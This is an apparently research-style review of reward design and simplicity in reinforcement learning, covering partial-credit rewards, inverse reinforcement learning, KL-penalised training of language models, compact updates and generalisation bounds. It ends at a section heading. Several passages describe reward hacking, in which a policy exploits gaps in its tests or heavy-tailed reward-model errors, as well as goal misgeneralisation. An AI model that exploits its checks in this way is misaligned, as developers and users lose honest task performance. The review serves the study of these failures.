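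In *FLARE*, a smaller model grades each step of an agent's work on software problems by how likely the step is to cause failure. Training adds the average grade to the usual reward of 1 for passing the tests. Scores rose on all four benchmarks, by 2.7 to 4.5 percentage points.

The grading model had learned from analyses of earlier failures, some of which drew on the correct solutions, so partial credit gave the agent information it could not have got from its own test results. *FLARE* is therefore good evidence that an informed judge helps, but weaker evidence that dense rewards help in themselves.

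### When success is rare

The other two papers suggest that partial credit matters most when full success is rare. In *Document Reconstruction Unlocks Scalable Long-Context RLVR*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) remove up to eight paragraphs from a long document and train a language model to put them back in order. Eight paragraphs have 40,320 possible orders, so a random order is almost never completely right, but it has a 63% chance of putting at least one paragraph in the right place.

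Training with partial credit for each correct position raised the average score on RULER, a separate test of long-document skills, from 68.9 to 72.2 for a Qwen model and from 58.8 to 67.1 for a LLaMA model. When only the exact order earned a reward, the LLaMA model did about as well, but the Qwen model did much worse. Xiao and colleagues suspect that rare rewards made its training unstable. The best reward can therefore depend on the model, even with the same task and data.

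In *Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train a video generator to solve puzzles by generating videos of the solutions. Before reinforcement learning, it solved 66.1% of mazes and 2.4% of FlowFree puzzles, in which coloured paths must connect matching dots and fill the grid. Reinforcement learning with partial credit raised these rates to 72.2% and 7.9%. Zhu and colleagues report that partial credit was crucial for the puzzles with low success rates.

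GRPO, the training algorithm all five papers use, makes this especially likely. It generates several attempts at the same problem and compares each score with the group's average. If every attempt fails, an all-or-nothing reward gives them all the same score, and the model learns nothing from that problem. At a 66.1% success rate, 96% of groups of eight independent attempts would contain both successes and failures, but at 2.4%, only 18% would.

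Choosing suitable problems can avoid this difficulty without changing the reward. Chen and colleagues kept only the questions for which 2 to 14 of the model's 16 trial queries were correct. Most groups then contained both correct and incorrect queries, so an all-or-nothing reward for query writing differed within the group. This may partly explain why their sparse version worked so well.

The rarity of rewards does not explain every result, because the agents in *FLARE* solved more than a third of their test problems without partial credit. It also matters whether a model can earn partial credit without getting closer to a solution. Putting a paragraph in the right position is progress, because it is part of the correct answer. But an example that satisfies a theorem's conditions is useless as a counterexample if the theorem's conclusion still holds. Similarly, 35% of FlowFree's reward is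 for keeping the original dots in place, which a video where nothing happens would presumably earn.

### Which comparisons tested generalisation?

Much of the evidence is about learning speed. Sowerby, Devidze, Molinghen and their colleagues measured how well agents learned the task they were trained on, as did Booth and colleagues when they compared algorithms and settings.

Chen, Xiao and *FLARE* test on new problems, but a higher score there can come from learning the training task better, generalising better, or both. To isolate generalisation, researchers would have to compare policies that do equally well on the training task.

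Zouak and colleagues come closest to this. Their two versions performed about equally well on the task they were trained on but differed widely on true theorems, which never appeared in reinforcement learning. The result held in all four runs when the prompt had the same form as in training. The main weakness is that the test consists entirely of true theorems, so a model that always gave up would get a perfect score. The all-or-nothing version did not always give up, though. It gave up on only about 10% of false statements, compared with 2% for the other version. Testing a third reward, with no partial credit but the same penalty for giving up, would show whether sparsity contributed to the difference.

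## Can a preference for simple rewards explain observed behaviour?

Inverse reinforcement learning starts from observed behaviour and looks for a reward that the behaviour maximises. Researchers use it to train robots from demonstrations and to study what motivates animals. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave the problem its standard form in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). They argued for learning a reward instead of copying a policy because the reward is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task" (quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, 2018). Many rewards fit the same behaviour, so the learner needs a way to choose between them, and simplicity is an obvious candidate.

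### Which rewards fit

Suppose an observer knows how the environment works and sees what an expert does in every state. Let R list the reward of each state, and let P* hold the probabilities of moving between states when the expert acts. The values of the states then satisfy V = R + γP*V, which gives V = (I − γP*)⁻¹R, where I is the identity matrix. The expert's policy is optimal exactly when no other action leads to better states on average:

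(P* − P_a)(I − γP*)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every other action a

P_a holds the probabilities of moving when the agent takes action a instead, and the inequality must hold in every state.

A reward of zero everywhere is consistent with any observed behaviour, because it makes every policy optimal. Usually many other rewards also fit the behaviour. Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that if any reward makes the expert's actions strictly better than the alternatives, infinitely many do, even when rewards that differ only in scale count as one.

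Ng and Russell choose among the solutions by maximising

Σ (margin in each state) − λ Σ |R(s)|

The margin is the expected value of the next state after the expert's action, minus the expected value of the next state after the best alternative. A large margin means that the reward clearly explains why the expert chose that action. The second sum is an L1 penalty, which favours rewards that are zero in most states. A limit on the size of each reward stops the margins from growing indefinitely. The result is a linear programme, which standard software solves quickly.

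### A corridor with four cells

Take a corridor of four cells, numbered from left to right, in which the expert always steps right. A step into either end wall leaves the agent where it is. With a discount factor of 0.5 and rewards between −1 and 1, the margins add up to

3.5R₄ − 2R₁ − R₂ − 0.5R₃

The penalty is λ per unit of reward, so a cell's reward is nonzero only if the absolute value of its coefficient is larger than λ.

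| Penalty λ | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| 0.5 to 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 to 2 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 to 3.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Above 3.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With a penalty between 2 and 3.5, the programme returns the natural explanation, that the expert wants to be in the last cell. Above 3.5, it returns a reward of zero everywhere, which doesn't explain the expert's behaviour.

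Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization*, derive this critical value for the general case and suggest searching for a penalty just below it. In one test, on a grid of 256 cells, the best policy for the recovered reward matched the expert's in 94% of cells. They also warn that the method is likely to return a reward of zero when an expert pursues several conflicting goals in turn, because no single reward makes all of its actions optimal. To handle such cases, they split the record into stretches and find a reward for each.

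The L1 penalty is only a rough measure of simplicity. The first and fourth rows of the table describe the same preferences, since doubling the fourth row and subtracting 1 gives the first, yet the penalty is four times as large for the first. Komanduru and Honorio instead minimise the total size of the rewards while requiring every margin to be at least 1, which rules out the zero reward. In the corridor, their programme gives a reward of −0.75 in the first cell and 1 in the last, so whether the expert appears to dislike the first cell depends on which of two reasonable preferences for small rewards is used.

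### What behaviour leaves open

Even unlimited data from one environment would not identify an agent's exact reward. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, for agents that maximise reward plus an entropy bonus, behaviour in a fixed environment determines the reward only up to potential-based shaping and changes to the reward in situations that never arise.

How much this ambiguity matters depends on what the reward is for. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) points out that many earlier methods could ignore it, because every reward that fitted the data served their purpose equally well. An engineer who wants to reproduce the expert's behaviour in the same corridor can use the reward in any of the first four rows of the table. The ambiguity becomes a problem when the reward has to guide an agent in a new environment, which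 is one of the main reasons for learning a reward.

In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) show that, for the standard models of behaviour, if the way the environment responds to actions changes at all, some rewards that fit the old behaviour perfectly are as wrong as possible in the new environment.

Suppose an agent turns down a sure reward of 0.4 for a gamble that leads to A or B with equal probability. It may value A at 100 and B at −99, or the other way round, because the gamble is worth 0.5 in both cases. If the probability of A then rises to 51%, the gamble is worth about 2.5 under the first reward but −1.5 under the second, in which case the agent would prefer the sure reward. Skalse and Abate prove a similar result for changes in the discount factor, because shaping terms that cancel at one discount factor don't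 cancel at another.

A preference for simple rewards can remove some of this ambiguity. If rewards depend only on the state and action, not on where the agent lands, the two explanations of the gamble become the same. If only one transition earns a reward, no two candidates differ by shaping. But Skalse and Abate note that such restrictions help only if the true reward satisfies them. If an expert values A at 100 and B at −99, a learner that assumes rewards don't depend on the outcome would mispredict the expert's behaviour only once the odds change, so the original data would not reveal the error.

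### Agents that make mistakes

The discussion so far has assumed that the expert acts optimally. People don't, and Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that this creates a worse kind of ambiguity. Observing an optimal agent in enough different environments can reveal its reward, apart from its scale and zero point, but if the agent is irrational, observing it in more environments may not help.

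Their argument starts by treating behaviour as the output of a planner p, which turns a reward R into a policy:

p(R) = π

Armstrong and Mindermann generously assume that the observer knows the agent's whole policy, including what the agent would do in situations that have not come up. The observer then has to split the policy into a planner and a reward. The planner contains all of the agent's skill, biases and mistakes.

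Any reward fits the observed policy π when paired with a planner that ignores the reward and always produces π. Without further assumptions, a helper that acts on a reward that fits may do at least half as badly as it possibly could.

Simplicity is the usual answer to this kind of problem, so they ask which pairs have the shortest descriptions. Consider a chess player who wants to win but looks only three moves ahead, and so often loses. All five of these pairs produce exactly the same moves:

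| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Looks three moves ahead for the best result | Winning |
| Indifferent: makes the player's moves whatever the reward | Zero everywhere |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for any move the player would make, 0 for others |
| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for any move the player would make, 0 for others |
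| Looks three moves ahead for the worst result | Minus the reward for winning |

The three pairs in the middle are degenerate, because they fit any policy and so give no information about what the player wants. They are also short. Adding one instruction, "apply the planner to the reward", turns a program for any pair that fits into a program for the policy, so no such pair can be much shorter than the policy. Each degenerate pair needs only the policy and another short instruction. If the two instructions together take 30 bits, a degenerate pair is at most 30 bits longer than the shortest pair that fits.

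The last row reverses both planner and reward. If −p is the planner that treats every reward as its negative, then

−p(−R) = p(R)

The two minus signs cancel, so the reversed pair fits whenever the original does, and describing it takes only a few more bits. This may be the most worrying result, because a helper that accepted the reversed pair would help the player to lose.

The final premise is that the pair people would endorse as sensible is considerably longer than the shortest pair. A learner that relies on simplicity alone will therefore settle on a different pair.

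### Is the sensible explanation really longer?

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the degenerate pairs are short, but they only conjecture the final premise. One of their reasons for believing it is that a sensible account of human behaviour has to state the size of every bias. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Such details make the account long, but they also make the policy long, because it includes what people would pay for chocolate and for wine.

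If the chess player really does look three moves ahead for a win, the shortest program for its policy may consist of that planner and that goal. A reward for "doing what the player does" then has to contain both, plus an instruction that turns them into a reward, so its description is slightly longer. Under a prior that gives a description of L bits a weight of 2^(−L), just 30 extra bits make a pair about a billion times less probable. The proof is therefore compatible with the sensible pair ranking first.

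Someone could similarly write the entire history of the universe into its initial conditions and add laws of physics that do nothing, yet few people conclude that Occam's razor is useless in physics. The analogy is limited, because someone who wants to help an agent needs to know which split of its policy into a planner and a reward is right. Predicting the agent doesn't require this, since every split predicts the same actions.

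Armstrong and Mindermann argue more convincingly from the variety of human judgement. People from different cultures explain the same behaviour differently, and individuals change their minds about which choices are rational. Two observers may agree on everything a person would do but disagree about which actions are mistakes. At most one of their accounts can be the shortest, and it may not be the one the person would accept. The brain may also contain nothing that corresponds neatly to a planner and a reward, in which case the shortest program for its behaviour need not contain a sensible planner-reward pair.

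The choice of language matters here too. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that some language gives the sensible pair a one-symbol name. They exclude such languages by requiring that operations like negation and "apply the planner to the reward" have short programs. This seems fair, since an observer would already need to know the sensible pair to pick a language that favours it. The reversed pair could also be shorter than the sensible one in the notation of control engineers, who often describe tasks as costs to minimise.

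Other measures of simplicity don't clearly do better. Penalising only the reward favours the indifferent planner with zero reward, so even a tiny L1 penalty has the same effect as an excessive one in the corridor. Penalising only the planner favours the greedy one. Counting running time as well as length may help exclude the greedy planner, which has to run the policy once for every possible action. But it doesn't exclude the indifferent planner, which runs the policy only once, and a planner that can read the reward's source code can avoid the repetition. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex excludes all three degenerate pairs, but not mixtures that use one of them in some states and another in the rest.

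### Fixing the planner

The usual solution is to assume a planner. Ng and Russell assume a perfect one. Many later methods assume a Boltzmann-rational agent, which takes each action with probability proportional to exp(βQ), where Q is the action's value under the best policy and β measures how reliably the agent picks good actions.

Skalse and Abate worked out how wrong these assumptions can be before the inferred reward becomes unreliable. If the method assumes perfect behaviour, any departure from it makes the inferred reward unreliable. If the method assumes Boltzmann behaviour, it still identifies the best policies as long as the agent takes the best actions most often, whatever the pattern of its mistakes. It ranks all policies correctly only if the agent does follow the Boltzmann model, though the assumed value of β can be wrong. A person who presses the snooze button most mornings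 and regrets it does not meet even the weaker condition, and the method would infer that the person prefers to be late.

Time preferences cause a similar problem. People often discount the future hyperbolically, meaning they are especially impatient about short delays. To correct for this impatience, a helper would need to work out what the same person would do with ordinary exponential discounting. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) shows that behaviour can leave the reward too ambiguous for this, even with the correct model of the person.

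An agent may also still be learning. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) finds that an observer generally can't recover a learner's full preferences from knowing only that its regret stays low, because the learner may reveal nothing about how it ranks the worse options. Assuming Boltzmann rationality restores a guarantee, which depends on how often the learner visits each state. But this is an odd assumption to make about a learner, because a perfectly Boltzmann-rational one would already have to know the value of every action.

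### Learning the planner from many agents

If people share most of their biases, observing many of them might reveal the planner. Suppose that 100 people share a planner of 1,000 bits and differ only in their rewards, which take 50 bits each. Writing the planner once and the rewards separately takes 6,000 bits. With the greedy planner, each person's reward must spell out their whole policy, which takes about 1,050 bits per person, or 105,000 in total. An indifferent planner doesn't fit at all, because it makes everyone behave alike. Pooling people therefore favours the shared planner over those in the degenerate pairs, provided that the biases really are shared and each reward is described separately.

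A preference for simple rewards doesn't determine the sign of a reward, meaning whether a person is seeking an outcome or avoiding it. If one planner and 100 rewards explain the behaviour of 100 people, a reversed planner that minimises reward explains it equally well once the sign of every reward is flipped. The reversed explanation takes at most a few more bits per person to describe, and no more in a language that describes goals as things to avoid. Observing more people doesn't help, because the same reversal works for all of them.

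Examples with known rewards make it possible to infer the rewards behind new behaviour. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) collect behaviour from tasks whose rewards they know and train a network to predict the reward of any state from that behaviour, without modelling the planner. With enough data, the method approaches the best possible inference for any kind of behaviour, including gestures and incompetent attempts, as long as new behaviour comes from the same source as the training examples. It scored close to the maximum on an existing test with suboptimal agents. On simulated robot-arm tasks, it inferred rewards about as accurately as the demonstrations allowed, however poor they were.

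These results don't contradict Armstrong and Mindermann, because the known rewards supply the information that behaviour lacks. If someone reversed the sign of every reward in the training set, the network would learn the reversed interpretation equally well. For people, the known rewards might come from laboratory tasks in which experimenters tell participants what to aim for. Using them elsewhere assumes that participants wanted what the experimenters asked for, and that they make similar mistakes in the laboratory and in daily life.

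### Normative assumptions

Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions of this kind normative, because they concern what counts as a preference and what counts as a mistake, and observing behaviour alone cannot establish them. They compare the problem to David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is. People routinely judge what others want, and often agree, so they must share some of these assumptions. One is that people usually try to get what they want, which would be enough to reject the reversed chess player.

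Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate the difficulty with a poker player, Alice, who holds a full house and calls. Bob can beat her only with four tens, which is unlikely, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice may want money and think she has the better hand because the odds favour her. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and think he has the better hand because he seems so confident. Both explanations fit the call, even though the two rewards are exact opposites in this hand.

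Watching Alice play when she knows Bob's cards would convince most observers of what she wants, but only because they assume that she would then act on her wishes. Looking inside her decision process could also help. If she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when it is high, she probably wants money. If she estimates it from Bob's manner and calls when it is low, she probably wants him to win. This interpretation requires knowing which part of the process represents the chance of winning, and nobody has labelled the parts of a human brain in this way.

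## Does reinforcement learning on language models prefer small changes?

A pretrained language model with 7.6 billion 16-bit weights takes about 122 billion bits to store, far too many for the Occam bound to give a useful limit. But the bound allows any description language fixed before anyone sees the training data, including one in which a single word stands for the whole pretrained model. The description then only has to cover the update (the difference between the trained and pretrained models), so it can be short.

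There are several ways to measure the size of an update, and they can give different results. An update that changes only one weight can alter every answer, and one that slightly shifts billions of weights can leave every answer the same. Developers usually measure the change in behaviour, using the KL divergence.

### The penalised objective

For a prompt x and an answer y, the usual objective is to maximise

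expected r(x, y) − β D(π ‖ π_ref)

where π_ref is the pretrained model, or whichever model training starts from. This is the earlier price on information, with whole answers as the actions and π_ref as the default policy, so the best policy has the same form:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp[r(x, y)/β] / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting π* into the objective turns it into

β ln Z − β D(π ‖ π*)

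The first term doesn't depend on π, and the divergence is zero when π = π* and positive otherwise, so no other policy does better.

Suppose a question has two possible answers, a right one with reward 1 and a wrong one with reward 0. The penalised optimum multiplies the odds of the right answer by exp(1/β). The table shows how often the model then gives the right answer.

| Right answer before training | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
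|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | 65% | 99.98% |
| 0.0001% | 0.0003% | 0.0007% | 2.2% |

As β approaches zero, wrong answers disappear, but the right answers keep their relative odds. If the pretrained model writes "1/2" 15% of the time and "0.5" 5% of the time, and both are correct, the trained model writes them 75% and 25% of the time.

### Staying close without a penalty

Reinforcement learning seems to stay fairly close to the starting model even when the objective has no KL term. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (*RL's Razor*, 2025) trained the language model Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, and a robot model, OpenVLA 7B, on picking up a can. The reward was 1 for success and 0 for failure. They compared this with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example answers from another source. When the two methods did equally well on the new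 task, the models trained by reinforcement learning kept nearly all their performance on unrelated tests, while the supervised models lost much more, especially after training on mathematics.

Shenfeld and colleagues studied what determines this forgetting in a small network that labels handwritten digits. Any even label is correct for an even digit, and any odd label for an odd one. The KL divergence from the original network, measured on the new task, explained 96% of the variation in forgetting. Three measures of how far the weights had moved explained 34% to 58%. In the language models, the KL divergence explained 71%.

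The likely reason is that reinforcement learning trains the model on its own answers. In the chemistry task, a method that reinforced the model's correct answers and ignored its wrong ones behaved much like GRPO. A method that learned from good and bad answers from other sources behaved like supervised fine-tuning.

Keeping only a model's correct answers produces a distribution of 75% "1/2" and 25% "0.5". It is 2.3 bits from the original model, closer than any other distribution that is always right. Supervised training on examples that always use "0.5" would move the model 4.3 bits away. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, policy-gradient training with a 0–1 reward converges to the closest policy that always succeeds.

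The theorem's conditions are fairly strong. For example, any mixture of two permitted policies must also be permitted, which is not generally true of neural networks. In the digit task, supervised training on the closest fully accurate labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning, which suggests that reinforcement learning came near the minimum without reaching it. The theorem is also about minimising D(π ‖ π_ref), whereas the best predictor of forgetting was D(π_ref ‖ π). This matters less, since D(π ‖ π_ref) still explained 93% of the variation in forgetting in the digit task.

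### Sparse updates and rounding

Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, instead compared the weights of public models before and after reinforcement learning and found that between 68.5% and 96% had not changed. For DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which trained for more than 8,000 steps, the figure was 86%. Supervised fine-tuning left only 6% to 15% unchanged. A KL penalty and gradient clipping together made almost no difference, with 69.8% of weights unchanged with them and 68.8% without. Supervised training on a model's own correct answers also gave sparse updates, so the source of the answers again seems to matter more than the algorithm.

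Much of this sparsity may come from rounding. The models used bfloat16, a 16-bit format with two or three significant digits. Near 0.02, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are about 0.00012 apart, so a weight of 0.02 that changes by 0.00001 rounds back to its old value. When Shenfeld and colleagues repeated their own training in a 32-bit format, performance was identical and the sparsity disappeared.

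Mukherjee and colleagues also retrained two models while freezing every weight that had not changed the first time, and got nearly the same models. This fits the rounding explanation too, because freezing a weight that would have rounded back has no effect. The sparsity is still some evidence that reinforcement learning makes smaller changes than supervised fine-tuning, but the public models had different training settings, which could explain part of the difference.

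A sparse update can still take many bits to describe. If 14% of the weights change, as in DeepSeek-R1-Zero, and their positions follow no pattern, listing the positions takes about 0.58 bits per weight in the model. For a model with 7 billion weights, that is about 4 billion bits before describing the changes themselves.

### Thirteen numbers

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) limits the size of an update directly. It freezes each weight matrix W and adds a product of two smaller matrices:

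W′ = W + γBA

At rank 1, B is a single column and A is a single row, so a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix needs 8,192 new numbers instead of 16.8 million. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) reports that rank-1 LoRA matched full training in reinforcement learning on mathematics for both Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. The Llama run trained 3 million numbers. Each attempt's reward provides at most one bit, so 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each could provide at most 320,000 bits, which is less than even rank-1 LoRA can store.

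This shows that a low-rank update is enough, but not that unrestricted training produces one. Mukherjee's and Shenfeld's groups both found that unrestricted updates had full or nearly full rank. Rank is a crude measure, though, because it counts every direction of change, however slight.

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, went much further with a method called TinyLoRA:

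W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + …)Vᵀ

U, Σ and V describe the main directions in which the frozen matrix already acts, and the P matrices are random and fixed. Training adjusts only the numbers v₁, v₂ and so on, which all the layers can share.

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 91% on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, after reinforcement learning that trained only 13 parameters (26 bytes). Supervised fine-tuning with 13 parameters reached only 83%. The size of the improvement is unclear because the paper gives two scores for the model before this training, 76% in the text and 88.2% in its main table.

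The average score over six mathematics tests, a more informative measure, rose from 40.3% to 50.1% after training 13 numbers, to 53.2% after training 196, and to 55.2% after training all 7.6 billion weights. Training 13 numbers therefore gave about two-thirds of the gain from full training. This comparison is approximate because Morris and colleagues took the scores for the untrained and fully trained models from earlier work.

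If the designer fixes the format beforehand, the description length of this update is 208 bits. With GSM8K's 7,500 training problems and 95% confidence, the Occam bound on the generalisation gap is then about 0.10. For an update of 3 million 16-bit numbers, the bound is about 47, which is far too loose to be informative.

### A guarantee from a compressed update

Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, turn this kind of calculation into guarantees for a model with 4 billion parameters. ("Non-vacuous" means that the bound is tight enough to be informative.) Their prior gives each update h a probability

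P(h) = 2^(−K(h)) / Z

where K(h) is its Kolmogorov complexity and Z is a normalising constant. In place of K, which is uncomputable, they use C, the size of the update after actual compression. With probability at least 1 − δ,

true accuracy ≥ measured accuracy − (1 + 1/√n) · √[ (C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(2/δ)) / (2m) ]

Here m is the number of prompts in the training set and n is the number of answers sampled per prompt. The 2 ln C term accounts for marking where the description ends. The proof follows that of the Occam bound.

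A language model picks each token (a word or part of a word) at random, so its measured accuracy depends on luck as well as on the prompts. Zhu and colleagues separate the luck from the model with the Gumbel-max trick. The trick draws a random number for every possible token from a fixed distribution, adds it to the model's score for that token, and picks the token with the highest total. If "7" has a score of 2 and "8" a score of 1, the model should choose "7" 73% of the time. With random numbers of 0.1 and 1.5, the totals are 2.1 and 2.5, so this time it chooses "8". The trick still chooses each token with exactly the probability the model assigns it.

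Once the random numbers used to sample an answer are fixed, the answer depends only on the prompt and the update. The proof can then treat the random numbers, like the prompts, as data drawn independently of the update. With m prompts and n answers per prompt, the error from the choice of prompts shrinks in proportion to 1/√m, and the error from sampling answers shrinks in proportion to 1/√(mn). When n is 64, the sampling term is an eighth as large as the prompt term.

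To get a short update, Zhu and colleagues first train a teacher with ordinary reinforcement learning, using rank-64 LoRA on Qwen3.5-4B. They then train a TinyLoRA student to imitate it. The student writes its own answers, and the teacher's probabilities provide feedback on every token. The teacher's size doesn't affect the bound, which depends only on the final update.

The student has 16 trainable numbers in each of 249 places, for a total of 3,984. Zhu and colleagues round each number to one of five values and compress the resulting list. For programming and general knowledge, over 80% of the numbers round to the same value near zero, so the list compresses well. They add 80 bits to the compressed size for the five values themselves, and 4 bits to record which of ten possible numbers of values they used.

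They estimate accuracy from 4,096 randomly chosen prompts instead of the whole set, which adds about 2.2 percentage points to the margin. The table's last column gives the total margin at 95% confidence, calculated from their formula.

| Task | Prompts | Update | Margin below measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 456,285 | 7,726 bits | 10.9 points |
| Programming | 504,885 | 3,426 bits | 7.7 points |
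| General knowledge | 438,908 | 3,710 bits | 8.3 points |
| Database queries | 2,544,390 | 7,987 bits | 6.0 points |

The guaranteed accuracies are 9 to 51 points above the untrained model's measured accuracy. The students keep 84% to 97% of their teachers' accuracy. Training TinyLoRA with reinforcement learning, without a teacher, lowers the guaranteed accuracy by 15 points on average.

These guarantees require many more prompts than training used. Each stage ran for 200 steps with 64 prompts per step, so the two stages together used at most 25,600. With m = 25,600, the formula's margins would be 24 to 37 points, even without the extra 2.2. Testing the finished student on 4,096 prompts that neither stage used would give a margin of only about 2 points. The compression bound is therefore more useful for explaining why a short update should generalise than for certifying a particular model.

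The theorem also assumes that the prior is independent of the prompts. Qwen3.5 came out in 2026, after some of the source datasets were public, so its pretraining may have included some of the questions. If it did, this assumption fails for those questions.

The compression bound doesn't cover prompts from a different source, so Zhu and colleagues tested each student on the other three tasks and calculated a separate guarantee that requires no compression. In nine of the twelve combinations, the guaranteed accuracy exceeded the untrained model's measured accuracy. Training on mathematics helped with every other task, while training on database queries made mathematics slightly worse.

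### Was the ability already there?

Zhu and colleagues interpret their bounds, which imply better performance on new prompts, as evidence of new capabilities. But a model can improve just by using an ability it already has more consistently. An update of 208 bits can hold little mathematical knowledge. Morris and colleagues suggest that the knowledge was already in the pretrained model and that training changed only the style, for example by making answers longer.

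Evidence for this explanation comes from training with meaningless rewards. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards assigned at random. Its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points when it was rewarded for correct answers.

Random rewards contain no information about which answers are right, so the improvement must come from the model and the algorithm. *Spurious Rewards* attributes it to clipping in GRPO, which can amplify behaviour that was already likely. With the usual limits of 0.8 and 1.2 times the old probability, a token with a probability of 0.85 has a lower limit of 0.68 and an upper limit of 1.02, which it can never reach. Clipping can therefore block decreases in its probability but not increases. A token with a probability of 0.02 can reach both of its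 limits, 0.016 and 0.024. Averaged over random rewards, the more likely token tends to gain probability.

One such behaviour in this Qwen model was working through problems in code, which tended to go with correct answers. Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* reports that the model did this about 65% of the time before training with spurious rewards and over 90% afterwards. A follow-up by the same researchers, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, found that an irrelevant prompt raised the model's MATH-500 score by 19.4% over the default prompt, without any training. Such a prompt is a very short description of a change in behaviour.

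Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that training claimed to improve reasoning should at least beat methods that need no training, such as showing the model a few worked examples. Otherwise, part of the apparent gain may come from a badly prompted baseline.

*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) argues that training with spurious rewards activates memorised answers to test questions that leaked into the pretraining data. However, its tests treat a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, which assumes much of the conclusion. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) used training data believed to be new to Qwen2.5-Math, and found that clipped updates with random rewards mainly changed how varied the model's outputs were.

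Results from Qwen may not apply to other models. Shao's group found that the benefit of spurious rewards did not carry over to other model families, and Morris's group found that Llama models needed about ten times as many trained numbers as Qwen models to reach the same performance. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) report in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* that random rewards on a narrow set of mathematics prompts can help a model that already favours the right answers, but that random rewards on a broad mix of prompts make outputs more random and reduce the model's abilities.

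Clay and colleagues also tested whether reinforcement learning can teach behaviour that a model almost never shows, by training models to produce a particular film quotation. When only the full quotation earned a reward, a model that initially produced it about 3.5% of the time learned it after 40 steps without progress, while a smaller model that began at about 0.5% never learned it. Giving partial credit for similar text allowed training to teach behaviour that the starting model had almost no chance of producing.

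At least for Qwen, very small updates probably succeed on mathematics in large part because the model already has the ability. This is compatible with a preference for small changes, since a small update is enough when it only has to select something the model can already do. But it also means that a small update is weak evidence that training taught the model a new general method.

### When a close policy is still a bad one

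A KL penalty is also meant to protect against mistakes in the reward. If the reward is reliable for ordinary answers, a model that stays close to its starting point should mostly give answers that the reward judges correctly. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show that this can fail. The name refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They write the measured reward as

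U = V + X

where V is the real value of an answer and X is the error. The result depends on how quickly large errors become rare. An error is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding a size t falls more slowly than any exponential in t.

Suppose the starting model produces errors of size R or more with a small probability q. Raising that probability to α increases the average reward by at least about αR and the KL divergence from the starting model by roughly α ln(α/q). If R is 1,000,000 and α is 1 in 100,000, the average reward rises by about 10. The KL divergence is then only about 0.00016 nats if the errors have a heavy tail, with q falling as 1/R², but about 10 nats if they have a light tail, with q falling as e^(−R).

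If the errors have a heavy tail, the model can get the same gain in measured reward with an arbitrarily small penalty by exploiting even rarer and larger errors. It behaves as before 99.999% of the time, so its answers are hardly any more useful, and the remaining answers could be very harmful. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of real value, weakening the penalty does increase real value, without limit if V has no upper limit.

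The theorem proves that such bad policies exist, but it doesn't show that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two reward models by scoring thousands of texts, and the results were mostly consistent with light tails. They also searched for text that one of the models scores too highly. Using the best example in 1% of answers would add about 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. But they warn that future rewards could have heavier tails, and that the assumption of independent errors probably doesn't hold in practice.

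Bounded rewards, such as 1 for passing a set of tests and 0 for failing, prevent this failure because no error can be arbitrarily large. But they can still reward wrong answers. If the starting model solves a programming task correctly 15% of the time and exploits a gap in the tests 5% of the time, the policy closest to it that always passes will exploit the gap in a quarter of its answers.

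## When does the simplest policy learn the wrong thing?

An agent can learn the wrong goal even when the reward is correct, because a simpler goal can earn the same reward in training. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first experimental demonstrations of this failure, which they call goal misgeneralisation. In new situations, the agent stays competent but pursues a goal other than the intended one, so it scores badly on the reward that trained it. By contrast, a model that exploits a gap in its tests has a faulty reward, and scores well on it without doing what its designer wanted.

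### The coin experiment

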